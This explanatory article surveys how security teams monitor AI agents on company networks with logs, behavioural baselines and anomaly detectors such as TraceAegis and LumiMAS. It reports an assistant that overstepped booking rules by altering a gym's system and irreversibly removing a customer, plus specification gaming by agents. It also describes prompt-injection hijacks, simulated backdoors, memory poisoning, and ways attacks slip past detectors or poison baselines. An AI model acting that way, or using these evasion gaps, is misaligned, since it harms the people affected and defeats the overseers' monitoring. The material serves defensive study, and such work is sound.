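# Detecting abnormal AI agents in enterprise networks with behavioural analytics and decoys

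## AI agents on a company network and the records they leave

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Companies run agents on their own networks to answer customers, write software and pay suppliers, and intruders use agents to attack those networks. To notice when an agent does something it should not, security teams can compare its actions with a behavioural baseline, a statistical description of what that agent normally does. They can also plant decoys, which are fake files, passwords or servers that no legitimate process should need, and raise an alert on any contact with them. Both methods rely on telemetry, the records that computers keep of what happened on them.

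### One invoice, step by step

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) says that an agent usually consists of a language model, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that passes text back and forth and tracks the task's progress. The framework and the loop together form the harness, which gives the model its tools and instructions and carries out its actions. The model only produces text, which can include a tool call, a request to run a named tool with given inputs. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data.

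Suppose that a supplier emails an invoice for 4,200 euros to a company whose accounts department uses an agent for incoming bills. (The case is invented, but nothing in it is exotic.)

1. The mail server accepts the message and logs the sender, the recipient and the time. The harness starts a process on a company server, and the endpoint sensor, a program that records processes, files and connections on that machine, logs the start.
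2. The harness asks the company's identity provider, the service that checks logins, for an access token. The identity log gains an entry with an account name and a time.
3. The harness sends the model its standing instructions and the text of the email. The model runs at an outside vendor, so the firewall logs an encrypted connection, its size and its duration. The vendor logs the text itself, under the company's customer account.
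4. The model returns a tool call to open the attachment, then another to look up the purchase order. Both pass through a gateway, a checkpoint between agents and tools, which logs each tool's name, inputs and result. The purchasing database logs a query.
5. The amounts match. The model returns a call to schedule the payment, and the payments application logs the amount, the payee and the account that entered it.

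A minute's work has left entries in eight logs, one of them at another company, and nothing links them automatically. An identical invoice might leave a different trail. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, notes that agents may act differently even when the prompts look identical.

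### Whose name is on the entry

The account name in the payments log depends on how the company set up the agent. The agent may use a person's access rights, share a service account (a login meant for software), or have its own identity.

Letting an agent borrow a clerk's access rights is convenient, and the crudest way to do it is to give the agent's harness the clerk's login. The agent's actions are then "indistinguishable, in every downstream log" from the clerk's own, according to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, describes this as common. It proposes a token that names both the person who granted the authority and the agent using it.

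When several agents share a service account, the account name doesn't show which of them acted. Suppose the invoice agent, a second agent that chases late deliveries and a nightly script all log in as "svc-finance". If one of them changes a supplier's bank details, the payments log shows only that svc-finance made the change. An investigator may still be able to tell the three apart by matching times and processes against the endpoint sensor's entries, if the clocks agree and someone kept those entries. Withdrawing the account's access stops all three, and a baseline for the account would mix their behaviour together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists shared credentials among the ways a company loses the trail from an agent to an accountable person. Another is an agent that serves several people while nobody logs which of them asked for which task.

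*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that service accounts tend to have long-lived credentials and standing permissions that nobody reviews, which makes them poorly suited to software that chooses its actions at run time from inputs its developer never saw. It recommends giving each agent a cryptographic identity that expires within minutes, plus a delegation that lists the person, the task, the permitted tools and an end date. The payment entry could then show both the invoice agent and the clerk.

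Logs can fail to show which agent started an action when agents hand work to each other. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), Agent A passes a task to Agent B, and the log records B's request to an outside service but not that A started it. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, would require every log entry to record who requested the action, which agent planned it, which one executed it, with what tool and on whose authority. Common practice appears to fall short of this. Booth, Fisher and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology were still asking the public, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), how companies should identify agents and how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way.

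### What each log leaves out

Identity logs record logins and tokens, but little of what the token's holder did next. A thief with the invoice agent's token produces much the same entries as the agent itself. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that companies make such theft easy when they use static keys or share keys among agents. It also warns that an intruder using a trusted agent's identity can evade detection models tuned to normal behaviour.

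Endpoint sensors record far more detail but reveal very little about the purpose of an agent's activity. Zheng and colleagues write that, at the level of files and processes, an agent writing a data analysis script looks the same as a hijacked one writing a malicious payload. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, also point out that a sensor on the host cannot detect processes inside a virtual machine, and that an agent running entirely in a provider's cloud leaves no trace on the laptop.

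Network records show which address a machine contacted, when, and how much data moved, but encryption hides the content. Model vendors often use content delivery networks that also serve unrelated sites, so the address may not identify the service the machine contacted. An agent whose model runs locally may not generate any outside traffic.

Gateway logs give the closest description of an agent's work because they record each tool's name, inputs and result, but they cover only calls that go through the gateway. If the invoice agent also has a shell, the gateway may record that a "run script" call succeeded but not what the script did.

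Application logs record an action's effect on the business, which is important for payments. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) observes that a network rule letting an agent reach the payments system does not limit which payments it may make. The application's log shows the amount and payee of each payment, but not the email that led to it.

None of these sources records why the agent acted, such as why it changed the bank details, which is often what an investigator most wants to know. The closest record is the harness's own trace. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and found that some logging systems capture the plans and rationales an agent writes out, along with inputs, results and permissions. They caution that a detailed log is not necessarily sufficient evidence. A written rationale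 is itself model output and may omit the line in the email that led to the decision. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends alerts for mismatches between an agent's stated intentions and its observed behaviour.

AgentSight, a monitoring tool built by Zheng and colleagues, is designed to link an agent's exchanges with its model to the system events that follow. It captures the text going to and from the model on the machine itself, where it is not encrypted, and also records system events. It then links a model response to events that follow within 100 to 500 milliseconds, come from the agent's own processes, or contain the same file names or web addresses. In one test, a coding agent was told to build a software project, but a hidden instruction on a web page led it to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and a second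 language model flagged them as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. AgentSight slowed three ordinary coding tasks by an average of 2.9%. The test is good evidence that the two kinds of record can be linked, but it covered one staged attack with no count of false alarms on harmless runs, so it is weak evidence of how well the tool would work in a busy company.

### Four cases a defender must notice

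The company's own agent can stray while pursuing its task. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an AI assistant booking gym classes altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve places earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) connected the incident with specification gaming, in which an agent takes a shortcut that technically achieves the goal but conflicts with what the user meant. Similarly, an invoice agent told to clear a backlog might approve bills that do not match their purchase orders. The defender has the full logs, but every entry may show a legitimate agent using rights the company gave it, because the fault lies in the content or sequence of its actions. Hunt argues in *AEBA* that permission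 is a poor guide to whether an action makes sense in context. He is chief product officer at Securonix, which sells behavioural analytics for agents, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the gym case supports it.

A hijacked agent is a legitimate agent that an outsider has steered. The outsider usually does this through prompt injection, which means placing text where the model will read it to make it follow someone else's instructions. For example, an attacker could add a line in tiny print to an invoice, telling the agent to replace the supplier's bank details. The defender has the same logs as for a straying agent, plus the planted text if a log kept the content of the email or tool result. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical variant in which an attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments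 through the agent. The audit logs look legitimate and detection comes late. The scenario follows directly from the way logs record actions under the agent's name.

Most of the useful logs are missing for an unsanctioned agent, one that staff run on company machines without approval. Its calls need not pass through the company's gateway, it has no registered identity, and its actions appear under the employee's own login. The remaining evidence comes from the endpoint and the network, where an agent looks a lot like a developer's ordinary software. Canale and Soulis call the closest lookalike a "behavioural twin", which is the same program running the same commands but connected to a web service other than a language model. They tested detectors on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads. Two rules that used only the pattern of processes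 and connections wrongly flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known model provider, flagged no twins and found every agent in most of its runs. In a separate test, however, only about one scan in three caught an agent that worked intermittently. They say the bench is too small to rank detectors.

An outside attacker's agent leaves the defender the least evidence, because its harness and instructions are on someone else's machines. The defender has only the requests it sends, the logins it tries and the processes it starts on any computer it gets into, and those traces alone do not show whether a person, a script or a model produced them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as split, since the victim holds the traffic, the model vendor holds the account behind the model calls, and neither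 can connect the two alone. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations were brought together. If an attacker runs the model on private hardware, there is no vendor log to search.

The cases can also be hard to tell apart. If an outside agent steals the invoice agent's token, its activity will look like the invoice agent's in the identity log.

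### Measuring a detector

A false positive is an alert raised by harmless activity. Recall is the share of harmful actions that raise an alert, and precision is the share of alerts that are caused by harmful actions. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, and it affects precision far more than most people expect.

Take some invented figures. A company's agents complete 100,000 runs a month and 20 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.02%. A detector catches 18 of the 20, so its recall is 90%. It also flags 1% of the harmless runs, which sounds modest and comes to about 1,000. The security team receives roughly 1,018 alerts, of which 18 are real, and precision is 1.8%. At ten minutes an alert, that is about 170 hours of work a month. In general, with recall *r*, base rate *b* and a share *f* of harmless runs flagged,

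precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Raising recall to 100% in this example increases precision only to about 2%, while cutting the false-positive rate *f* from 1% to 0.1% increases it to about 15%. When harm is rare, most of the gain comes from raising fewer alerts on harmless runs, which baselines and decoys do in quite different ways. The harm done by a false positive also depends on what follows the alert. Canale and Soulis estimate that an analyst loses a few minutes reading it. If the alert puts a notice on an employee's screen, it interrupts someone who did nothing wrong. Canale and Soulis expect that a detector that did this at every software build would lose its users' trust within a day.

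## How a behavioural baseline for an agent is built

Dorothy Denning set out the basic idea in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She reasoned that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer system will use the system abnormally, so a program could catch intruders by comparing audit records with a statistical profile of each user. Her proposed measures included how far a count lies from its usual mean and how likely one event is to follow another, and both still work for agents. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) credits Forrest and colleagues with extending the approach to programs by recording the sequence of requests each program makes to the operating system. Security companies later sold the idea as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), software that keeps baselines for people and machines, including agents,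 and scores departures from them.

The methods for building a baseline have changed less than the entities being monitored. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, describes a common routine of splitting the log into sessions or time windows, converting each one into a form that a program can compare, and computing a score. For an agent, someone also has to decide beforehand whose behaviour the baseline describes, and afterwards how high a score must be to raise an alert.

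### Choosing the entity and the features

The obvious entity to baseline is the agent under its own identity, if the company has given it one. But "the invoice agent" may still be too broad, because the same harness can run on different language models. Sanna trained detectors on runs from one model at a time, using six models in all. Half of the runs were normal, and half contained a simulated backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular word or file triggers. The detectors classified 92.7% of runs correctly when the test runs came from the model they had trained on, but only 49.2% when they came from another, which is no better than chance. Training on runs from all six models, with the model's name as an extra feature, brought accuracy to 90.6%. So a company that changes its invoice agent's model should probably treat the agent as a new entity.

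A company can also keep baselines at several levels. It might compare the invoice agent with its own past behaviour, with other finance agents, with the clerk who delegated the work, and with the organisation as a whole. A payment to a new country may be unusual for this agent but routine for the department. A newly installed agent has no past behaviour, so the company can compare it only with the wider baselines.

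Features are the measurements that stand in for behaviour. Sanna used 51 of them:

- 12 describe actions, such as how many files the agent read and how varied its tools were.
- 15 describe sequence, such as repeated pairs of calls and loops.
- 14 describe data flow, such as the size of outputs compared with inputs.
- 10 describe timing, such as the delay between steps.

In one of the simulated attacks, the agent read an average of 12.3 files per run, compared with 2.1 in normal runs, and its largest output averaged 18 kilobytes, up from 3.

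Baselines for people also commonly use working hours and network destinations. Hours are less useful for an agent that starts whenever an email arrives, although a burst of payments at 3 a.m. may still be odd if suppliers send their invoices during the day. Destinations should be more useful, because the invoice agent needs to contact only a short list of addresses, and a hijacker who wants to take data out usually has to make it contact a new one.

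A harder choice is whether to record tools by name. Names carry a lot of information while the agent's toolset stays the same. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, compared detectors that read tool names with detectors that used only general features, such as the length of a run, the share of calls that write data and the size of the results. The name-based detectors did better until fewer than about half of the test calls went to tools that had appeared in training. Below that point the general-feature detectors did better, because the name-based ones had never trained on the new tools' names. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely removed this reversal.

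*Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) proposes a coarser code that reduces every step to one of four letters, which roughly stand for changing something, looking up something new, checking earlier work, and planning. Each run becomes a short string, so runs can be compared across agents with quite different tools. The coding program can classify an unfamiliar tool by its parameters, but it can't infer planning from tool calls, so the agent's own model has to label those steps. Because there are only four letters, saving a draft and paying a supplier get the same one.

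### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Over eight weeks the invoice agent has read an average of 40 supplier records an hour, with a standard deviation of 8, meaning that a typical hour lies within about 8 of the average. One afternoon it reads 400. The simplest anomaly score counts standard deviations from the mean:

score = (400 − 40) / 8 = 45.

Any sensible threshold would catch a score of 45, but the choice of threshold matters for smaller departures. Suppose the company alerts on any score above 3, which here means more than 64 records in an hour. If the hourly counts follow a bell curve, an agent will exceed that threshold by chance in about one hour out of 740, or roughly once a month if it runs around the clock. One false alert a month is tolerable, but fifty agents with ten features each would produce nearly 500 a month. Raising the threshold to 5 would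 remove almost all of them, but an agent could then read 79 records an hour, about double its norm, without triggering an alert.

Hourly counts of an agent's activity rarely follow a bell curve, partly because workloads vary, as when an accounts department gets busier at month-end. A company can avoid assuming that they do by setting the threshold from the agent's own history, for example at the level that only one past hour in a thousand exceeded. It then needs a few thousand hours of history to set the threshold with any confidence.

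Counting records doesn't capture their order. The simplest model that does estimates the probability of each call given the previous one, based on past runs. The detector converts this probability *p* into a "surprise" of −log₂ *p* bits. Each extra bit means that the call was half as likely.

| Next call after "read invoice" | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the purchase order | 0.92 | 0.12 bits |
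| Ask the clerk a question | 0.07 | 3.8 bits |
| Change the supplier's bank details | 0.0005 | 11.0 bits |

Bits add where probabilities would multiply, so a detector can total them over a run. However, totals penalise long runs. A hundred ordinary calls at 0.12 bits each come to 12 bits, more than the single change of bank details. Detectors can use the average or the highest surprise instead, but the average dilutes one very strange call in a long run.

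A call that has never happened before would have a probability of zero and therefore an infinite surprise. A common remedy is to add one to the count of every possible call. If the agent has 12 tools and the log holds 20,000 past calls made after "read invoice", a call never seen in that position gets a probability of 1 in 20,012 and a surprise of about 14.3 bits. With only 50 past calls in the log, the same call would score about 6 bits, not far above a question to the clerk. A new baseline therefore has trouble distinguishing calls that have never happened from those that are just uncommon.

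This model also considers only the previous step and ignores the contents of each call. If an agent reads an invoice, looks up a purchase order and schedules a payment, each step appears normal, even if the purchase order belongs to a different supplier.

### TraceAegis

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that checks the order of an agent's tool calls and then whether their contents are consistent with each other. The team, from the National University of Singapore and the Chinese company Ant Group, designed it to use only tool-call traces collected at a gateway. A company that runs an agent may not have access to its detailed prompts or internal reasoning, often because someone else treats them as confidential. Gateway logs don't require that access, and they preserve the order of the calls.

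One test agent does triage for a clinic. It takes a patient's description of symptoms, calls one tool to fetch a list of accepted symptom keywords and another to recommend departments, and then fetches a checklist from each recommended department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may fetch their checklists in either order. A detector that stored whole sequences would need examples of both orders.

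TraceAegis avoids this problem by sorting tools into levels. It first gives each tool the earliest position at which it appears in any normal run, then adjusts the levels until they agree across all the runs. In the clinic, the keyword tool is on level 1, the recommendation tool on level 2 and the departments on level 3. Tools on the same level are interchangeable. The program can now split the patient's run into two "execution units" whose order no longer matters. One goes from keywords through recommendation to orthopaedics, and the other ends at psychiatry.

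A language model then reads the units and writes a rule for each. It extracts the condition "knee pain" and the action "suggest orthopaedics" from a run in which knee pain led to orthopaedics. If another run does the same for arm pain, the model merges both symptoms into one rule. When a new run arrives, TraceAegis splits it up in the same way and flags it if any unit has an order that never occurred in the normal runs. If the order passes, a language model compares the unit's conditions with the rule. A run in which foot pain leads to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the order check but fail this comparison.

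Liu and colleagues tested this on the clinic agent and on a purchasing agent for a car manufacturer, which must find the right division, budget class and sourcing method before it submits a request. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent. Half of the abnormal runs followed a new, malicious sequence, such as searching the disk for sensitive files. The other half kept a familiar sequence but broke its logic, for example by sending a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, to the equipment division.

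The scores depend on which language model writes and checks the rules. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis found 96.3% of the abnormal clinic runs with a precision of 96.7%, and 93.3% of the abnormal purchasing runs with a precision of 93.0%. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, it found only 71.3% of the abnormal purchasing runs, with a precision of 76.7%. The profile also helps, since DeepSeek-V3 found only about three quarters of the abnormal runs on either agent when Liu and colleagues had it judge the runs directly. Most of the benefit comes from the levels. Removing them lowered the DeepSeek version's F1, a single score that combines precision and recall, from 0.965 to 0.756, while removing the content rules lowered it to 0.908.

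In the purchasing tests, TraceAegis caught all 150 abnormal runs that had a new sequence of steps, whichever language model it used, but even the best versions missed 20 of the 150 that followed a familiar sequence. A hijacked invoice agent that follows its usual steps but pays the wrong account would fall into the second group, which is harder to detect.

The researchers also tested TraceAegis on a working vulnerability-detection agent at a technology company, where an internal team staged attacks in a sandbox. In one, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 staged changes to the agent's sequence of steps. This 94.3% is recall, although the paper calls it accuracy, and the paper does not report how many false alarms TraceAegis raised on the company's ordinary runs.

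Going by its published scores, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged about 10 of the clinic agent's 300 normal runs (3%) and 21 of the purchasing agent's 300 (7%). About half of the test runs were abnormal, so precision would be far lower where attacks are rare. Abbasi and colleagues note that TraceAegis was also not tested under changed conditions or on a second benchmark.

Another limit is that new runs can add permitted orders to the profile but never remove one, so a hijacked run in the history would make its sequence permanently normal. The content check is also lenient, presumably to allow for varied wording. A condition passes if one of its items resembles one in the rule, and extra items don't count against it, which might let through a call with one familiar detail and one altered detail. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) objects that TraceAegis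 needs labelled templates for every scenario. Liu and colleagues derive their rules automatically, so "templates" may overstate the manual work, but someone still has to collect several hundred runs of each agent and make sure they are clean. Both test agents follow workflows with a fixed outline, and an agent with a shell and an open-ended task would have much less fixed structure for the levels to capture.

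### Detectors that score whole runs

In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues classify three of nine anomaly detectors as using explicit signals, such as counts, timings and repeated steps. The other six keep more of the run's text and compare it with the task or a safety requirement, mostly with a language model as the judge. Three of the nine detectors show how much the results depend on what counts as abnormal.

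*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a baseline in Denning's sense, because its detector trains only on normal runs. The detector uses three autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. Because they are trained on normal runs, they rebuild similar runs accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so the error serves as the anomaly score. The first autoencoder handles figures such as duration, tool use and the amount of text processed, the second handles the meaning of what the agents write, and the third combines the two.

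Solomon and colleagues trained the detector on more than 2,000 normal runs of each application, including a trip planner and a property adviser, and tested it on sets of 200 runs, half of them faulty or under attack. The combined version averaged 75.0% accuracy, catching 76.8% of the bad runs and wrongly flagging 26.7% of the normal ones. Accuracy varied widely by attack. It was 94.1% against a web page that lured agents into following one deceptive link after another, because the attack made the runs visibly longer. It was 47.7%, slightly worse than guessing, against false information planted in the agents' reference database. The autoencoder that used only the text reached 71.5% on that attack. A language model that reviewed the alerts afterwards removed about 60% of the false ones.

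The threshold is somewhat suspect because Solomon and colleagues picked the value that worked best on a separate set of 200 runs, again half of them abnormal. A company that has never recorded an attack on its invoice agent has no such set and would have to choose its threshold from normal runs alone.

*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports much better figures for a different target, runs that go wrong without an error message. The study used 16 features of each run and tested on a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant. The strongest method trained only on normal runs draws a tight boundary around them and flags whatever falls outside. It classified 96.5% of the stock-market runs and 89.6% of the research runs correctly. A method that also trained on labelled failures reached 98.0% and 94.8%, a surprisingly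 small improvement. The normal-only method flagged about 3% of harmless stock-market runs, a figure calculated from the published scores.

Part of that success probably comes from the labels. Pathak and colleagues counted a run as anomalous if it left the path an expert had defined, contained an error, or used any agent or tool more than once. The features that most influenced the detectors were the number of tools, steps and agents, which are closely related to the labelling rule. Most of the failures the detectors missed were short detours with normal-looking counts. The method trained only on normal runs missed all 13 of the stock-market failures that the label-trained method missed.

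Sanna's detectors aren't strictly baselines, because Sanna trained them on labelled backdoored runs as well as normal ones. The 92.7% also rests on a favourable selection of runs. Sanna included a backdoored run only if at least two of its features were more than one standard deviation from the average for normal runs. This excluded any backdoor that left the agent's measured behaviour unchanged, which a behavioural detector would be expected to miss.

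A single ranking of these detectors would not mean much, because the share of anomalies in their test data varies widely. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for agent traces and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the evaluations varied that share to test its effect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) adds that some failures barely alter the shape of a run. An agent that omits a required action still produces ordinary text and tool calls. The paper's detector therefore compares each step, rather than the whole run, with a reference built from successful runs.

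### What companies sell

Commercial products appeared while this research was still at an early stage. In January 2026 Exabeam, a security company that already sold UEBA, announced an extension for agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam targets AI agent risk with connected, AI-driven security workflows* (2026), the extension models agents' normal behaviour, puts an agent's activity on a single timeline for investigators, and rates how well prepared a company is to supervise its agents. Steve Wilson, Exabeam's chief AI and product officer, said the company was the first to apply UEBA to agents. He also argued that security teams need to know what is normal for an agent, because "brittle guardrails" will not be enough. Securonix, Hunt's employer, sells a competing service.

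SiliconANGLE reports no recall, precision or false-alarm rate for Exabeam's release. The eleven evaluations in Abbasi and colleagues' audit include neither company's product. Public evidence of how well these services work appears to come only from the companies that sell them, so buyers have reason to ask for a trial on their own logs, with some staged attacks mixed in, before relying on the alerts.

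### Are agents easier to predict than people?

Agents are arguably easier to baseline than people because their jobs are narrower. An invoice agent has perhaps a dozen tools and one kind of task, while a clerk changes roles, covers for colleagues and looks things up out of curiosity. The agent also repeats its task thousands of times a month, so it quickly produces plenty of history for a baseline. TraceAegis works as well as it does because its test agents have this regularity.

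Pathak and colleagues make the opposing argument that an agent decides its steps as it goes, so the same model can take different paths even when given the same request and instructions. Changing the model or the instructions can also change the path. Sanna adds that runs vary with the difficulty of the task and the available tools, which makes "normal" hard to define. Exabeam also emphasises unpredictability, claiming that tools built for static users and devices cannot manage agents, but it has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a new tool.

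Sanna's measurements suggest that both sides are partly right, about different features. Across the six language models, eight of the 15 sequence features were stable and none was highly unstable. Half of the ten timing features were highly unstable, though some of that instability may be due more to the providers' hardware and network delays than to the models. The order of an agent's work therefore seems easier to describe than its pace. But the stable features were not enough on their own to separate backdoored runs from normal ones. Several of them hardly varied, with almost exactly the same average for every model, so they can't reveal much.

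Giving an agent a narrow job doesn't guarantee few false alarms either. Solomon and colleagues' applications each did one job and had more than 2,000 normal runs to learn from, but the combined detector still flagged about a quarter of the harmless runs. None of these studies measured a person doing the same work, so the comparison with people still rests on plausibility. It is most convincing for an agent with few tools and a fixed workflow, and much less so for a coding assistant that can write and run its own programs.

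Even the narrow agent's predictability helps the defender only if an attack disturbs the pattern. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction for the invoice agent to pay a different account. The agent can still read the invoice, look up the purchase order and schedule the payment, all in the usual order and at the usual hour, with only the account number changed.

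## Why an unusual action need not be a harmful one

That payment is harmful and looks ordinary. The opposite case is far more common. The invoice agent pays a supplier in Portugal for the first time, the baseline gives the payment a very low probability, and the supplier turns out to be new and perfectly genuine. An anomaly score measures how improbable an action is, but the security team wants to know whether it is harmful. Treating the score as a sign of harm depends on three premises:

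1. An agent's normal behaviour is stable enough to model.
2. Harmful behaviour departs from it.
3. Harmless departures are rare enough that people can review the alerts.

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why machine learning worked well for product recommendations and spam filtering while few working networks used it to find attacks. They concluded that finding attacks is a different kind of task, because machine learning is best at recognising things that resemble its training examples, whereas an anomaly detector has only examples of normal behaviour and must treat everything else as suspect. That is reasonable in a closed world, where the examples cover everything normal, but network traffic is too varied for that. Mistakes are also more serious than in product recommendation, where a shop loses very little by suggesting the wrong book, because every false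 alert takes an analyst's time and a missed attack can be ruinous. Even when an alert correctly identifies an anomaly, the analyst must still work out what it means. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to keep a detector's scope narrow and to be clear about which attacks it is for. Monitoring an invoice agent is a narrower task than monitoring a whole network, so their pessimism may not fully apply to it.

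### Normal behaviour can change overnight

A company can give its agent a new model, prompt or set of tools in an evening, whereas a clerk's habits change over months. Sanna's detectors did no better than chance on runs from an unfamiliar model. Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect of new tools by hiding the names of familiar ones at test time. As the share of recognisable tools fell from 100% to zero, the share of harmless runs flagged rose from 19.2% to 65.7% for one detector and from 4.5% to 73.7% for another, although the runs themselves had not changed. A version of the second detector trained with some names hidden flagged between 5.3% and 7.0% throughout.

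The company may not even know that the model has changed, because a provider can update the model behind an unchanged name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a change in a version of GPT-4o whose name includes a release date, which customers would expect to stay fixed. Under the same protocol, an effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper's explanation, a silent update, is an inference from one case, and the provider's account is unknown. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet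 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. This is weaker evidence of an update, because a model can answer the same request differently by chance.

The best response to these problems is to keep a separate baseline for each combination of model, prompt, tools and harness, and to build a new one when any of them changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict version of this. When a provider releases a new model version, the company suspends the agent, clears the old data, builds a new baseline in a validation run, and reinstates the agent only if it passes. The paper does not measure how well this works. Suspending an agent could also be expensive for an accounts department at month-end, and an update that the provider doesn't announce would not trigger the procedure.

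To notice silent updates, a company can replay a fixed set of saved tasks at regular intervals. *RADE* (2026) defines a simple drift statistic for comparing successive versions of a system:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)],

where *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* gives for request *x*, such as answering, declining, passing the matter to a person or authorising an action. Suppose the company replays 500 saved invoices and 25 of them now have a different outcome, so *D* is 5%. That may or may not mean anything. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, whose work *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises, found that the same version of a model disagreed with itself 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. The company therefore needs to replay the invoices twice on the old version first, to learn how much disagreement is just noise. As *RADE*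 acknowledges, the statistic also misses changes in content when the outcome type stays the same. A payment to the wrong account still counts as "authorise", so someone has to check the answers too.

Resetting the alert threshold takes less work than rebuilding the baseline but fixes less, because it can control the number of alerts without making the detector better at telling which runs are harmful. Abbasi and colleagues moved detectors to an unfamiliar kind of work, such as from email and banking to coding, and then used 200 unlabelled runs to choose a threshold that restored the old alert rate. One detector's average false-positive rate fell from above 50% to between 22% and 31%. After the same adjustment, another detector caught only 12% to 27% of the attacks.

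An agent with a narrow role, like those on which Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis, can still follow a stable pattern, but only until its configuration changes. At some companies, that may be a few weeks.

### A baseline that learned from an intruder

A baseline describes whatever happened while the company was collecting data, including any compromise. Axelsson (2000) listed this among the known problems of anomaly detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, noting that an attacker might teach the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

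The effect can be large. The invoice agent in the earlier example read an average of 40 supplier records an hour with a standard deviation of 8, so an hour with 400 reads scored 45. Now suppose a hijacker was already at work during the eight weeks of data collection, and the agent read about 400 records in one hour out of ten. The mean rises to 76 and the standard deviation to about 108. The same hour now scores

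(400 − 76) / 108 ≈ 3.0,

which falls just short of the alert threshold of 3 before rounding. The extreme hours have inflated the very measure of spread that the detector uses to judge them.

A score based on the median and the range containing the middle half of the hours would be more robust here. Neither figure moves much when a tenth of the hours are extreme, so the score would still be about 39. But robust statistics protect a baseline only while the bad data are a small minority, and they don't help with sequence rules such as TraceAegis's, where a single hijacked run can make an order of calls permanently acceptable.

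The other remedy is to retrain only on data that someone has reviewed. The company quarantines new runs and adds them to the baseline only after a person has checked the unusual ones and a sample of the rest. Reviewers will miss things, especially actions that looked ordinary. But if the company later learns when an intrusion began, it can discard every baseline that includes data from after that date and return to an older version, provided it kept one.

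When an agent changes often, its baseline needs frequent retraining to keep up with the drift, but each retraining is another chance for contamination by an intruder's activity. One compromise is to build the first baseline for each new version from test invoices in a closed environment, where no outsider can plant instructions. A person would then have to approve any large difference from the previous baseline. Test invoices are tidier than real ones, so the company would have to accept more false alerts at first.

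### Harm with tools the agent may use

An invoice agent must be able to schedule payments, so someone who hijacks it to steal money needs no new tool, login or network destination. The same is true of someone who hijacks a mail agent to send a confidential file or a support agent to issue a refund. Intruders can also imitate normal activity.

In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) studied an attack that produces the same pattern of actions as normal work. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false information in an agent's stored notes, and the agent later retrieves it and sends data to the wrong place. When the agent could get the planted information only through a logged tool call, a retrieval came before the sending in all 289 successful attacks that Leong examined. But an agent that looks up a colleague's address and then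 emails a report follows the same pattern, which appeared in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions across 13 models. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of alerts based on this pattern would be real. Leong had recommended the pattern as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew the recommendation, concluding that the pattern is a precondition of the attack and not a sign of malice.

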